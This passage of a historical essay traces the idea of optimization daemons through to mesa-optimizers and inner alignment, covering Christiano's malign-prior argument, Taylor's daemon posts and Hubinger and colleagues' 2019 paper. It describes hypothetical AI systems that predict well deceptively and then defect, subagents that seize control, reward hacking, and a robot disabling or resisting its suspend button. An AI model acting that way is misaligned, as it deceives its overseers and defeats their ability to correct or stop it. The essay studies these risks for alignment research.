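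"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) places the problem earlier, in the training of the first AGI. Engineers apply the optimization pressure by using gradient descent to search for a model, and the AGI they get may itself be the daemon. On this view, they can't start with an aligned AGI and ask it to be careful, because they first have to solve the problem of getting one.

The four conditions make the difference clearer. The first two apply to both engineers and an AGI. The third assumes an AI that understands daemons and wants to avoid them. Gradient descent can't understand anything, so its users would have to understand daemons instead. The fourth condition requires that whatever the optimizer creates share its goals. This is easy to state for an AGI that designs its subagents deliberately. For gradient descent, it means that the trained system must pursue the training objective, which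 is inner alignment. The page therefore contains the requirement but treats it as something a well-designed AI would take care of.

The Arbital page addresses whether the objective was the right one better than Yudkowsky's earlier essays do. The daemon's goal differs from the AGI's, whatever the AGI's goal is, so specifying that goal better would not prevent the takeover. *AI systems as Optimization daemons*, by the blogger asksathvik, quotes a passage that makes this more explicit. The passage shares some wording with the Arbital page and is probably a summary of it, though its origin is uncertain. According to the passage, using enough computing power to optimize a sufficiently general system by results will produce a new optimizer that "probably isn't perfectly aligned with the fitness criterion", and this could happen anywhere inside an AGI where there is enough optimization and enough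 freedom in what it can produce.

On this page, Yudkowsky combined most of the ideas he had kept separate until 2008. He described a search process that produces a planner whose goal only correlates with the search's criterion, and he included a warning about AI. He didn't argue that daemons are likely in practice or give an example of how one would arise in an ordinary training run.

### When Yudkowsky wrote it

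The page is undated. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives its publication date as "probably in 2016", and the current LessWrong entry, which names Yudkowsky as the author, repeats the estimate. The website's history narrows the range only a little. According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, Yudkowsky, Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote there from about 2015 to 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* gives 2017 as the year the project ended.

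Arbital's page identifiers, short strings of digits and letters, are indirect evidence of when the daemons page was created. The site's description of itself, *Arbital* (Andreev, 2015), has the identifier 3d and dates from 30 March 2015. Its log of changes mentions pages 1sm to 1sq on 30 January 2016, page 3yw on 1 June and page 43m on 8 June, so the identifiers seem to run in order. If they do, and the daemons page is 2rc, it existed by 1 June 2016, because 2rc comes before 3yw. Neither the ordering nor the number 2rc is confirmed, and the identifiers don't give a firm earliest date.

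A page's identifier also shows only when the page was created. Yudkowsky could have changed the wording at any time until the project closed, so the surviving text may differ from the first version.

The best outside evidence is two posts about daemons by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, which the LessWrong Wiki dates to 11 and 23 February 2017. The first uses the word without defining it, so Taylor evidently expected her readers to know it already. The idea was therefore circulating among alignment researchers by early 2017 at the latest, and probably by the first half of 2016, which fits Wei Dai's recollection.

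### Agents inside a predictor

Christiano reached a related worry from a very different starting point. His post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) concerns an idealised method of prediction called Solomonoff induction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later exposition that credits the argument to him, describes the method as a way to assign a probability to any finite string of symbols.

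The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. Before seeing any data, it gives each program p a weight that depends on the program's length in bits, ℓ(p):

weight of p ∝ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so short programs count for much more than long ones. These starting weights are the universal prior. When data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the data. It then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

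Suppose only two programs remain, one of 1,000 bits and one of 1,010 bits. The shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. If they disagree about the next bit, the predictor gives about 99.9% probability to the shorter program's answer. Running time makes no difference, because the weights depend only on program length.

Christiano's argument, with some steps spelled out, is:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. A few simple rules, run for long enough, can produce great complexity, and in some of these universes intelligent agents will evolve.
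2. A program's output is a string of bits, so a program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for reading bits from some place in it. Agents in that universe can work out which places a short rule would pick, and they can control what is written there.
3. The agents may realise that somewhere else, someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions. If they can influence those predictions, they can influence that other world.
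4. To gain influence, they must first predict correctly, since one wrong bit eliminates their program. So they work out what data the other world's predictor is receiving and reproduce them.
5. When a decision matters enough to them, they output whatever will lead the predictor's user to do what they want.

The argument also has to show that an honest program would not outweigh the agents. An honest program for predicting a camera's recordings might describe our universe's laws of physics and then specify where the camera is, and both descriptions take up bits. A program containing agents has to describe their universe and a place to read from, but the agents will choose a place that is easy to describe. They also work out for themselves which camera to imitate, and they can concentrate on cameras whose recordings inform important decisions. This takes a great deal of computation, but the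 prior does not penalize computation. It is hard to establish whether these advantages make their program effectively shorter, since nobody can list the programs and compare them.

The predictor's objective in this argument is to predict correctly, and nothing is wrong with it. The failure comes from what the search for good predictions finds. Unlike the network in the tank story, which could not choose when to go wrong, the agents in Christiano's argument predict well on purpose and stop when it suits them. More varied data might not expose them, because they would try to predict the new data correctly too. The argument therefore does better on the third question, whether the objective was right, than any text from before 2016, and it adds deliberate deception.

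The argument about Solomonoff induction is much further from actual training. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require running infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. A practical predictor has limited time and memory, and may never consider a program that simulates a universe. The worry applies to practical predictors only if their search can also find reasoning systems that predict well in order to pursue their own goals.

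Critics object that even in the idealised case, the agents would have to investigate many possible universes to find the ones where people rely on such predictors. In return they would get a small share of influence, in competition with other agents who want different things. A defender can reply that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could manage this search. Reproducing data that depend on the exact history of another world might be harder.

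The discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* focuses on computing power. One participant points out that the argument works only if it takes less power to understand a predictor well enough to control it than to run it. This participant thinks such a gap may be possible and would find it very interesting. Another replies that such gaps are common, since almost any problem has several algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency. The reply is plausible as a general point about algorithms, but it doesn't show that agents could predict this predictor with little enough computing power to manipulate it.

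### The rocket to Neptune

In her first post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor asks whether an agent that reasons as well as possible would have this problem. She said the post mostly restated things Christiano had already said. In her example, an agent wants to design a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a working rocket, but they could also put robots on board that will pursue the aliens' values once they reach Neptune.

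The agent might reasonably expect the aliens to design better rockets than it could. Taylor compared this to humans with very powerful computers, who might find that the easiest way to solve a mathematical problem is to build an unaligned AGI to solve it. But she found the agent's position odd. The simulation runs inside the agent's own reasoning, and she did not see why the agent would learn more by "thinking about thinking about rockets" than by thinking about rockets.

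She built a small model to find out:

- A rocket design is a string of bits. It succeeds if a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any string into another that looks random, turns it into a string starting with 100 zeros.
- The first bit of the design determines whether the rocket is treacherous.
- The agent would like a successful rocket that isn't treacherous, but it would rather have a treacherous success than a failure.
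- The aliens know two successful designs, one treacherous and one not. The agent knows neither.

A random string has about one chance in 10^30 of succeeding, so the agent can't realistically find a design by trial and error, but it can easily check one. The aliens send the treacherous design, and the agent confirms that the rocket will reach Neptune and builds it.

In this model, the agent can read the first bit, so it knows that the aliens' design is treacherous, but it has nothing better to build. Taylor assumed that both sides follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects given its present situation. An agent that could credibly refuse all treacherous designs might get the honest one, because the aliens would then gain nothing by sending a treacherous one. But an agent that follows causal decision theory will build the treacherous design once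 it has received it, because refusing would leave it with no rocket.

Taylor traced the problem to the assumption that the aliens know something the agent doesn't. If the agent could see both designs, it would ignore the aliens' message and pick the honest design. Since the agent is running the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn whatever the simulated aliens work out. She therefore thought an ideal agent might avoid daemons by taking into account every logical fact its own computation produces.

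Existing methods, such as MIRI's logical inductor, did not do this. The inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, place bets. A trader can have the result of a calculation before the inductor as a whole does, and at first the inductor can get it only from the trader's bets. Taylor thought a better design might be possible. The main obstacle would arise if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to reason about some fact, and there were no way to extract those agents' knowledge directly. She noted that this would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, because some intellectual tasks would then be easier for minds with certain values.

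The replies focused on how much computation extraction would take. One commenter described an agent that could solve a problem of size n exactly in time proportional to 2^n, or approximately in time proportional to n² with an algorithm it only partly understands. When n is 50, the first figure is about 10^15 and the second is 2,500. The fast algorithm may have a small, unknown bias, so the agent might do well to treat it as a hostile agent with information of its own. Another reply was that the agent must have some reason to believe the algorithm works, and could probably use that reason to learn what the algorithm "knows". The response was that this might take as long as solving the problem exactly. So the fast algorithm's hidden knowledge could be available in principle but take too much computation to extract in practice, which is what matters for any system people could build.

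The post is also some evidence about motive, because a researcher who wanted daemons to keep the estimated risk high would probably not have begun by suggesting that an ideal agent need not have them. Christiano took up the intuition in *Open question* (2018), which refers readers to Taylor, so her work reached at least one person who helped develop the later idea.

### An immune system against daemons

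Twelve days later, after conversations with Christiano and several others, Taylor partly changed her mind. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she wrote that her earlier argument was probably right in some cases but not in general. She now expected even a maximally efficient agent to have daemons and to use some of its resources to control them.

Taylor pictured such an agent as a tree. The top level has a supergoal, the next level has subagents with subgoals, those subagents have subagents of their own, and so on. The goal can become corrupted at each level as it passes down, and a corrupted subagent is a daemon. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against rogue subgoals doesn't apply to this model, because its subagents do some of the work of pursuing goals themselves.

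Taylor nevertheless suspected that at least one defence was compatible with maximal efficiency. Daemons that take over an AI would lose control to daemons of their own unless they had defences. Unless this goes on forever, it ends with some agent whose defences work. She admitted that the argument was not very formal.

Her analogy was cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but then the whale can't gather food, and the cancer would need protection against further cancers. Any organism that lives as whales do has to use some of its resources to suppress cancer, so cancer doesn't put whale values at a particular disadvantage against the values of another such organism.

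This compares kinds of agents, so it gives limited reassurance about any single agent. Whales can do well as a species while individual whales die of cancer. If people depended on one powerful AI, they would want to know whether that AI would keep its goals, and the existence of other AIs with equally good defences would not help them much.

Taylor pointed out that the defence would fail for an agent that cares only about what happens in an idealised computation but runs on real hardware. The agent will defend itself against errors that can occur in the ideal version, such as those from random sampling, but it has no reason to defend itself against a row hammer attack. In that attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that nearby bits change, and a daemon could use this to take over. Designers therefore can't treat hardware faults as random accidents, because something inside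 the system may look for ways to exploit them. Taylor thought it might help to give the agent a general motivation to have little impact on the world, which might protect people even if nobody could specify what they cared about.

One could also give up some efficiency in exchange for stronger defences, but Taylor worried that the losses might multiply across levels. For example, the world might spend 10% more on security against nations, each nation 10% more on security against its cities, each city 10% more on security against individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. If the increases compound, seven levels multiply total spending by 1.1^7, or about 1.95, and more levels raise it further. Taylor did not know how realistic this "fractal" picture was, but she expected the possibility to get in the way of a formal analysis of AI alignment.

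One commenter defended the possibility she had set aside, that it is "daemons all the way down". An agent that is itself a daemon might accept that its own daemons will sometimes overtake it, because it gains as much on average from overtaking others. A daemon that used resources on defences could keep its position but would fall behind its competitors. The most efficient agents would then pursue some compromise among the values that efficient daemons tend to have, and human values would not have a large part in it. The commenter considered this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to be false, but doubted that the overhead of defences would be large enough to create an unrecoverable problem for people today, and thought it mainly ruled out a proof that an aligned AI could match any competitor's efficiency in the limit.

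Another reply, probably from 2019 or later because it uses the word "mesa-optimizers", questions whether good minds produce daemons at all. Its example is the brain's visual system, which does a great deal of processing and never seems to attempt a takeover, and it adds that calling an optical illusion a daemon would be silly. The example shows that a powerful system can contain heavily optimized parts that don't try to take control. Yudkowsky's second condition would predict this if the visual system is too specialised to contain a planner with goals of its own.

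## From daemons to mesa-optimizers, 2018 to June 2019

Most of the daemons people described up to 2017 arose inside a powerful AI that already existed. Christiano, however, was working on what he called prosaic AI alignment, the problem of aligning advanced AI built with roughly the machine learning methods already in use. With those methods, the AGI itself has to come from training. In 2018 he asked how training might produce daemons and what the people doing the training could do about it.

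### Failures that good average performance can hide

In *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, a post from 1 February 2018, Christiano argued that good average performance on the training data is not enough, because a powerful system might still fail in new or rare situations, and a single failure could quickly do irreversible damage.

Testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a trained system behaves disastrously on one input in a million. Testers who try a million random inputs have about a 37% chance of seeing no disaster. If the system handles a billion requests, it will cause about a thousand disasters on average. Training can miss such failures too, because gradient descent corrects a network's errors on the training data and has nothing to correct if those data never bring out the bad behaviour.

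Christiano was mainly interested in "malign" failures, in which a system remains competent but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. He called a failure "benign" if the system performs badly only because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. Benign failures could still be disastrous when the stakes were high, but he thought eliminating them all was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures seemed less likely to him, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. The CoinRun agent's failure was malign in this sense, though harmless.

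He listed three families of remedy:

- **Adversarial training.** An adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail catastrophically, and the developers train the system on what it finds. The adversary may miss some failures, however. Christiano imagined that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth one. The thirtieth would then take 34 years and the fortieth about 35,000. Developers could make the search easier by letting the adversary change some of the system's internal computation as well as its inputs, but an adversary with too much freedom could make any system fail.
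- **Verification.** Developers look for a proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for large networks, and someone also has to specify formally what counts as bad. One option is to use a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, because it would not have to run once the system was in use.
- **Transparency.** Developers look inside the network to learn why it behaves as it does, and under what conditions it would behave differently.

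He illustrated transparency with a story about evolution. Aliens simulate human evolution to get a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and give them alien problems to solve. The humans solve every problem, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test their behaviour. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

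Christiano called the story exotic and somewhat implausible, but he expected the same thing to happen in messier practical cases. In earlier comparisons, evolution was the optimizer, and people failed to pursue what it selected for. In this story, humans stand in for the trained AI and the aliens for its developers. The aliens test for exactly what they want, which is correct solutions, so the story also answers the third of the four questions, whether the objective was the right one.

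Christiano had a reason to hope that transparency would work. Gradient descent makes a network intelligent only because intelligence improves its performance in training, so a part that is never active during training can't become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that was active during training, when researchers could have examined it. But if they then train away every fault they can understand, incomprehensible faults may remain. He thought that developers with any doubt about their methods should treat one glimpse of a potential catastrophe as a near miss and rework the whole project.

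A commenter on the post doubted that these techniques could provide guarantees, because an adversary would have to find every way the system could fail, and a single missed failure could be enough for a catastrophe. The commenter also thought that verification would need far more queries to the system than training does. Christiano replied that this might not hold if the property to verify was easy to satisfy and the task the system was trained on was hard.

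Christiano wrote in the post that the difficulty of optimizing worst-case performance, if combined with an "unlucky empirical situation", was one of the most likely reasons prosaic alignment might be impossible. The post does not use the word "daemon", but *Mesa-Optimization* records that the quoted words link to the Arbital page on daemons. So Christiano knew the idea and counted it among the main threats to his own research programme sixteen months before the 2019 paper. This is evidence against the weaker form of the charge, at least as applied to him, unless outer alignment already looked tractable in February 2018.

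### Could the smallest circuit be a daemon?

In May 2018, Christiano's *Open question* applied the daemon idea to a setting closer to ordinary training. If someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future, the search may find a daemon. Like the agents in his argument about Solomonoff induction, the daemon would predict well only while doing so served its own goals.

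He didn't know whether this was a real problem. He was fairly convinced that it was one for Solomonoff induction and suspected that it also affected some realistic learning procedures. He thought people could probably patch it, but he wanted a strong argument that they had solved alignment, and not knowing was enough to worry him.

His question was about boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that turn input bits into output bits. Suppose many circuits can predict a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy. Could the one with the fewest gates be a daemon? He suspected that it could not, and his reasoning was roughly this:

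1. A daemon must contain gates that do the predicting, along with gates that work out whether predicting well would serve its goals.
2. As long as it is solving the problem, the answer to "Should I predict well?" is yes.
3. Someone could therefore remove the gates that work out the answer and build in "yes".
4. The result is a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and can never decide to stop, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit.

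Christiano connected this to Taylor's suggestion that an agent could extract the knowledge of the minds it simulates. His question is easier than hers because a search for the smallest circuit implicitly covers every possible way to extract that knowledge.

He saw two difficulties. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's parts might be tangled together, even to the point of encryption. In that case, no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into a smaller circuit, even if a smaller circuit existed. That would rule out the most natural kind of proof, which would show how to build the smaller circuit.

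The question also had limited practical importance, because real training methods favour simple algorithms, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and a simple algorithm may still need a lot of computation. Christiano admitted this but thought the puzzle resembled more important ones and that working on it would produce useful concepts.

In an undated and tentative reply, a commenter called Eli tested the intuition on humans, who are daemons of natural selection. If it applied to them, someone could in principle remove everything in a human that doesn't work toward inclusive genetic fitness and be left with a smaller fitness maximizer. But humans don't have one part that pursues fitness and another that waits for a chance to act against it. They pursue their own goals, and in the ancestral environment this happened to produce descendants. Removing the part with the wrong goals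 would therefore also remove the part that produced the descendants.

Eli also considered the counterargument that one could perhaps build a fitness maximizer from human brain machinery, and that it might be no larger than a human brain, since goals seem to account for almost none of a brain's size. The smallest solution would be a daemon if aiming at something other than fitness were the most compact way to achieve fitness, but Eli knew of no good reason why that would be true.

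Sorg and his co-authors found in 2010 that a limited agent can serve a goal better if it has a different one. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. A child who dislikes pain will avoid stubbing its toe without having to work out, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would, that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. So a circuit with a useful stand-in goal might be smaller than one that works out everything from the real goal. Christiano's argument therefore seems stronger for a daemon that predicts well as part of a plan than for one whose ordinary goals happen to lead to good predictions.

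Hubinger and colleagues took up the question in the 2019 paper, with the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer. A later argument against the conjecture is that even a minimal circuit might do some learning while it runs, and that learning could produce a deceptive optimizer.

### Subagents that nobody meant to create

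Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI also worked on the problem. Their *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated essays from late 2018, described the theoretical difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is made of parts, which may work against it or against one another. Demski and Garrabrant called preventing this "subsystem alignment".

In their example, an agent that wants to save the world decides it needs money and creates a subagent that cares only about money. The subagent may then suggest plans that look like good ways to make money but destroy the world to make more. This is close to the "subgoal stomp" Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, and to a branch of Taylor's tree of subagents. An agent that creates subagents deliberately can at least choose their goals carefully.

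Demski and Garrabrant also worried about subagents that arise by accident. If an optimizer searches a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents, it may select one because its results look good. That agent may not have exactly the same goal as the optimizer, but it has a reason to appear to. The argument holds whether the optimizer is an AGI or a training algorithm, so it applies to neural networks too. Garrabrant later co-wrote the 2019 paper with four others, and the paper thanks Demski, so subsystem alignment is directly linked to inner alignment.

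### Outer and inner losses

Machine learning researchers already used the words "outer" and "inner" for nested loops of optimization. OpenAI's *evolved policy gradients*, a 2018 method, has two such loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns a task by gradient descent on a loss function (a measure of error) that the outer loop supplies. The outer loop adjusts the loss function based on how much reward the agent earns after learning. This is much like the division between evolution and learning in Ackley and Littman's simulation.

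In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen applied the pattern far more widely, arguing that firms, animals and some AI systems all combine two levels of optimization. The outer level is a slow but accurate test, such as bankruptcy or death, that shapes a faster inner process. The inner process has its own measure of success and may be misguided. A firm that goes bankrupt learns at most one bit from a failure that may have resulted from billions of decisions. Firms therefore need quicker internal measures, such as the number of daily users, even though a firm can have many users and still lose money.

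Gwern's example from AI was a DeepMind system that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. Across matches, an evolutionary process selected among 30 agents according to who won, replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones, and changed the internal rewards. Selection would eventually remove an agent that earned many points while its team lost. Gwern also quoted Tooby and Cosmides on adaptation-executers, which connects the biological idea to reinforcement learning.

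Gwern's newsletter *December 2018 News* (2018) links to the essay, and GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, lists Gwern's link to it under 12 January 2019. The essay therefore appeared about five months before the 2019 paper. The date of its wording is less certain, because Gwern later revised it and the surviving text cites work from after January 2019. But DeepMind's 2018 paper on the Quake system, which the essay quotes, distinguishes "inner optimization" from "outer optimization", so those terms were available in 2018.

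Gwern treats the outer loss as the true standard and asks how far the inner loss may stray from it. That gap resembles the one in inner alignment, but the essay has no counterpart to outer alignment, which concerns the gap between what people want and what they measure. Gwern is also more optimistic. As the essay's title suggests, he sees the outer process as a backstop that will eventually correct a bad inner goal. Such a backstop works only while selection continues and each failure is small enough to survive. The correction may not come once developers stop training a system and release it, or if the system's first serious mistake is fatal.

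Hubinger and colleagues explain their terms differently. They call the inner problem "inner" because it lies entirely within the machine learning system, whereas the outer problem lies between that system and the people outside it. They do not credit Gwern with the terms, and they and Gwern may simply have used words common in the field.

### From daemon to mesa-optimizer

Christiano still used the older term, "optimization daemons", in *What failure looks like*, which Hubinger and colleagues cite. He applied it to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, which he said can arise in machine learning training as they do in a competitive economy or an ecosystem. By then the term covered products of ordinary training, even when no AGI was involved.

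In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the daemon framework "potentially misleading" and hope to replace it. They object that it came from discussions about humans and evolution, and so encourages people to think of the optimizer as something like a human. They also warn that a neural network is itself the mesa-optimizer if the algorithm it runs is a search, so a mesa-optimizer need not be a subagent hidden inside the network.

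They add that they generally imagine the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent that decides to create another, though some of what they write also applies to that older case.

Hubinger and colleagues also separate the inner alignment problem from the outer alignment problem, which they call "traditional". Earlier authors had often treated the two as one. Jan Leike and colleagues had already named the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward on which developers train a system and the reward the system seems, from its behaviour, to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues describe inner misalignment as one source of that gap. Separating the two problems lets a reader ask where the error arose when an AI has a bad goal, a question that Soares and Fallenstein's example of contraception had left unanswered in 2014.

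### When training would produce a search

Yudkowsky had claimed that enough optimization pressure could create an optimizer, without explaining why ordinary training would favour one. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Imagine N different situations, each of which requires its own way of behaving. The developers have a total amount of optimization P, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. They can use it to tune responses to particular situations, or to build a network that does an amount x of searching whenever it runs. Building that ability costs f(x), and the rest of P has to be divided among all N situations. Training then favours the x that maximises

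(P − f(x))/N + x

The network can direct all of its own searching at the situation it is in, so x is not divided by N. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best choices are then:

| Situations (N) | Tuning per situation | Searching by the network (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

When there are few situations, it is better to work out nearly everything in advance, but when there are many, it is better to train a network that can work things out for itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it can't show that real training finds such networks. But it makes Yudkowsky's claim testable, because it predicts that search becomes more likely as tasks become more varied.

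They also suggest other conditions. A preference for simple algorithms can favour search, because a general method for solving mazes may take less space to describe than all the turns in one long maze. Memory also favours search, because it lets a network store intermediate results. A limit on computing time disfavours search, because searching is slow. Some search algorithms may also be hard for gradient descent to reach, because it improves a network in small steps and half of a search algorithm may be useless.

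### Why the learned goal would differ

A network that searches also needs a goal to search for. Hubinger and colleagues express the problem in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, π_θ is its behaviour, and E is an average. Training chooses the parameters whose behaviour does best by the base objective, O_base, while the network chooses the behaviour that does best by its own objective, O_mesa. Training never compares the two objectives directly. The 2010 formula for optimal rewards has the same structure, except that the designers could read the agent's goal.

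In one of the paper's examples, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the base objective rewards light. Nothing else turns on the lamp during training, so a network whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is light. The delay is enough to show that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects networks by their behaviour, which is the same in both cases, so it may still produce the wrong goal.

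In another example, a cleaning robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This keeps the floors clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Its developers rewarded it for clean floors, so a better description of what they wanted would not have helped. On the third question, these examples are as clear as the CoinRun experiment two years later.

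A learned stand-in goal can reduce the computation a network needs, as the thirst penalty did for the agents of 2010. Limiting a network's computing time may therefore make a mesa-optimizer less likely to arise, but more likely to have the wrong goal if it does.

Evolution illustrates several of these points. Plants mostly follow fixed responses, while animals with brains can search for a good action in an unfamiliar situation. Hubinger and colleagues also identify two differences between evolution and machine learning. First, natural selection shapes brains through DNA, which favors compact designs, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly. Second, early humans could not learn from their senses that genes existed, so they would have needed an inborn model of genes to care about spreading them. A trained network may have much better evidence about its objective. Human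 indifference to genetic fitness is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it would be without these differences, although knowing an objective does not make an agent adopt it.

### The reasons the authors gave

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argued that the problem needed analysis because it was not known whether future machine learning systems would produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. It took it as certain that systems of the time did not. The paper contains no history of the project.

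Hubinger and colleagues also pointed to recent machine learning research that they thought came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In "Learning to Reinforcement Learn", Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network that could handle very varied environments without further training, and argued that it must have acquired a learning procedure of its own. Yan Duan and colleagues claimed to have trained a reinforcement learning system that itself did reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky did not have this evidence in 2008. A network with its own learning procedure is much closer to an optimizer inside an optimizer than a network that sorts photographs of tanks.

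"Risks from Learned Optimization" never gives progress on outer alignment as a reason for the work. It comes close when it calls the work "timely" and says that, without knowing how hard inner alignment is, it is unclear how to assess proposals such as iterated amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to oversee the training of a more capable AI and then repeat the process. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Both are largely attempts to give AI systems a better training signal, so by 2019 researchers at least had candidate solutions to outer alignment. A sympathetic reader could conclude that these proposals naturally led researchers to ask what might go wrong even with a good training signal. A defender of the charge could reply that researchers raised the new problem just as they found possible solutions to the old one.

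However, Hubinger and colleagues do not describe outer alignment as solved or nearly solved. They write that if mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to prevent, solving both inner and outer alignment becomes critical. If developers find a way to stop AI systems from optimizing at all, they suggest, inner alignment and parts of outer alignment might not need solving, because a system that isn't an optimizer may not push a flawed objective to a harmful extreme. They call their work speculative, and the first possibility in their conclusion is that advanced systems are very unlikely to contain mesa-optimizers, in which case inner alignment would not be a concern.

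## When specifying the right goal began to look tractable, 2016 to 2026

Testing the charge also requires a date for when outer alignment began to look tractable. Three dates are plausible. In 2017 researchers trained agents on a reward learned from human judgements, in 2022 the same method made language models much better at following instructions, and in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4.

### A robot that closes its eyes

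In mid-2016 both machine learning researchers and MIRI regarded specification as an open problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Christiano was one of its six authors. They thought that talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation, so they used an office-cleaning robot as their running example.

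Two of the five problems come from a wrong objective. In the first, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage. The second is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make more of them. If the designers notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested about ten partial remedies for reward hacking but wrote that fully solving it "seems very difficult".

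A third problem arises when designers can judge a result but it's impractical to do so often. One suggestion was to train a model to predict their judgements from a few examples and use its predictions as the reward. Christiano and Amodei tried this on a larger scale a year later.

In the last two problems, the designers have the right objective but the system still behaves badly, for example because its training data were too narrow. Three years before "outer" and "inner" alignment had names, Amodei and colleagues had thus separated a wrong objective from a right one that a system learns badly. But they said that in the second case the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit that description well, because an agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level would run past the coin even if it knew where the coin was. Their list has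 no clear place for a system that understands its situation but has the wrong goal.

### Filling a cauldron

Yudkowsky's talk *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), which he gave at Stanford on 5 May, a month before that paper, was also largely about specification. In its abstract, he asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. The question is only about which preferences to write down, and assumes that the agent will have them.

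MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the talk, explains the difficulty with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose a robot gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as keeping the workshop dry and everyone in it alive. It also gives the robot no reason to stop. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure, and the score has no penalty for the extra water.

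One of the two kinds of repair Yudkowsky considered was to subtract a penalty for the robot's impact on the world, measured by how much the outcome differs from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But under this rule, a robot that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway, because that keeps the number of deaths unchanged. Amodei and colleagues considered a similar penalty and noticed another difficulty: doing nothing may itself be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

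The other repair is a suspend button. The robot gets its score for filling the cauldron while the button is off, and for suspending itself once someone presses it. If the robot expects a higher score in one of these cases, it will try to bring that case about, by pressing the button itself or by stopping people from pressing it. Yudkowsky therefore considered adding a correction, θ, to the score for suspending:

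θ = (best expected score for filling the cauldron) − (best expected score for suspending)

For example, if the robot can expect at best 0.95 from filling the cauldron and 0.99 from suspending, θ is −0.04 and both options are worth 0.95. The robot then has no reason to prefer either position of the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it disconnects the button, it can no longer do well at suspending, but θ rises to cancel the loss. The robot therefore acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Yudkowsky called the problem open and said that researchers could not yet even define "low impact".

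These problems would be just as hard if optimization daemons could never arise. Another problem in the talk, whether an agent that rewrites its own code will keep its goal, also assumes that the agent already has the goal its makers chose. Yudkowsky had probably written the Arbital page on daemons by about this time, but he worked through problems of this kind in a public introduction to the subject. This is some evidence for the weaker form of the charge, that inner alignment became central only later.

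### The second connection

Eleven months later, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave inner alignment much more weight in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares 2017, transcript). He began with the same cauldron and suspend button, and early in the talk he described the serious question about advanced AI as how to make sure that "the objectives we've specified are correct".

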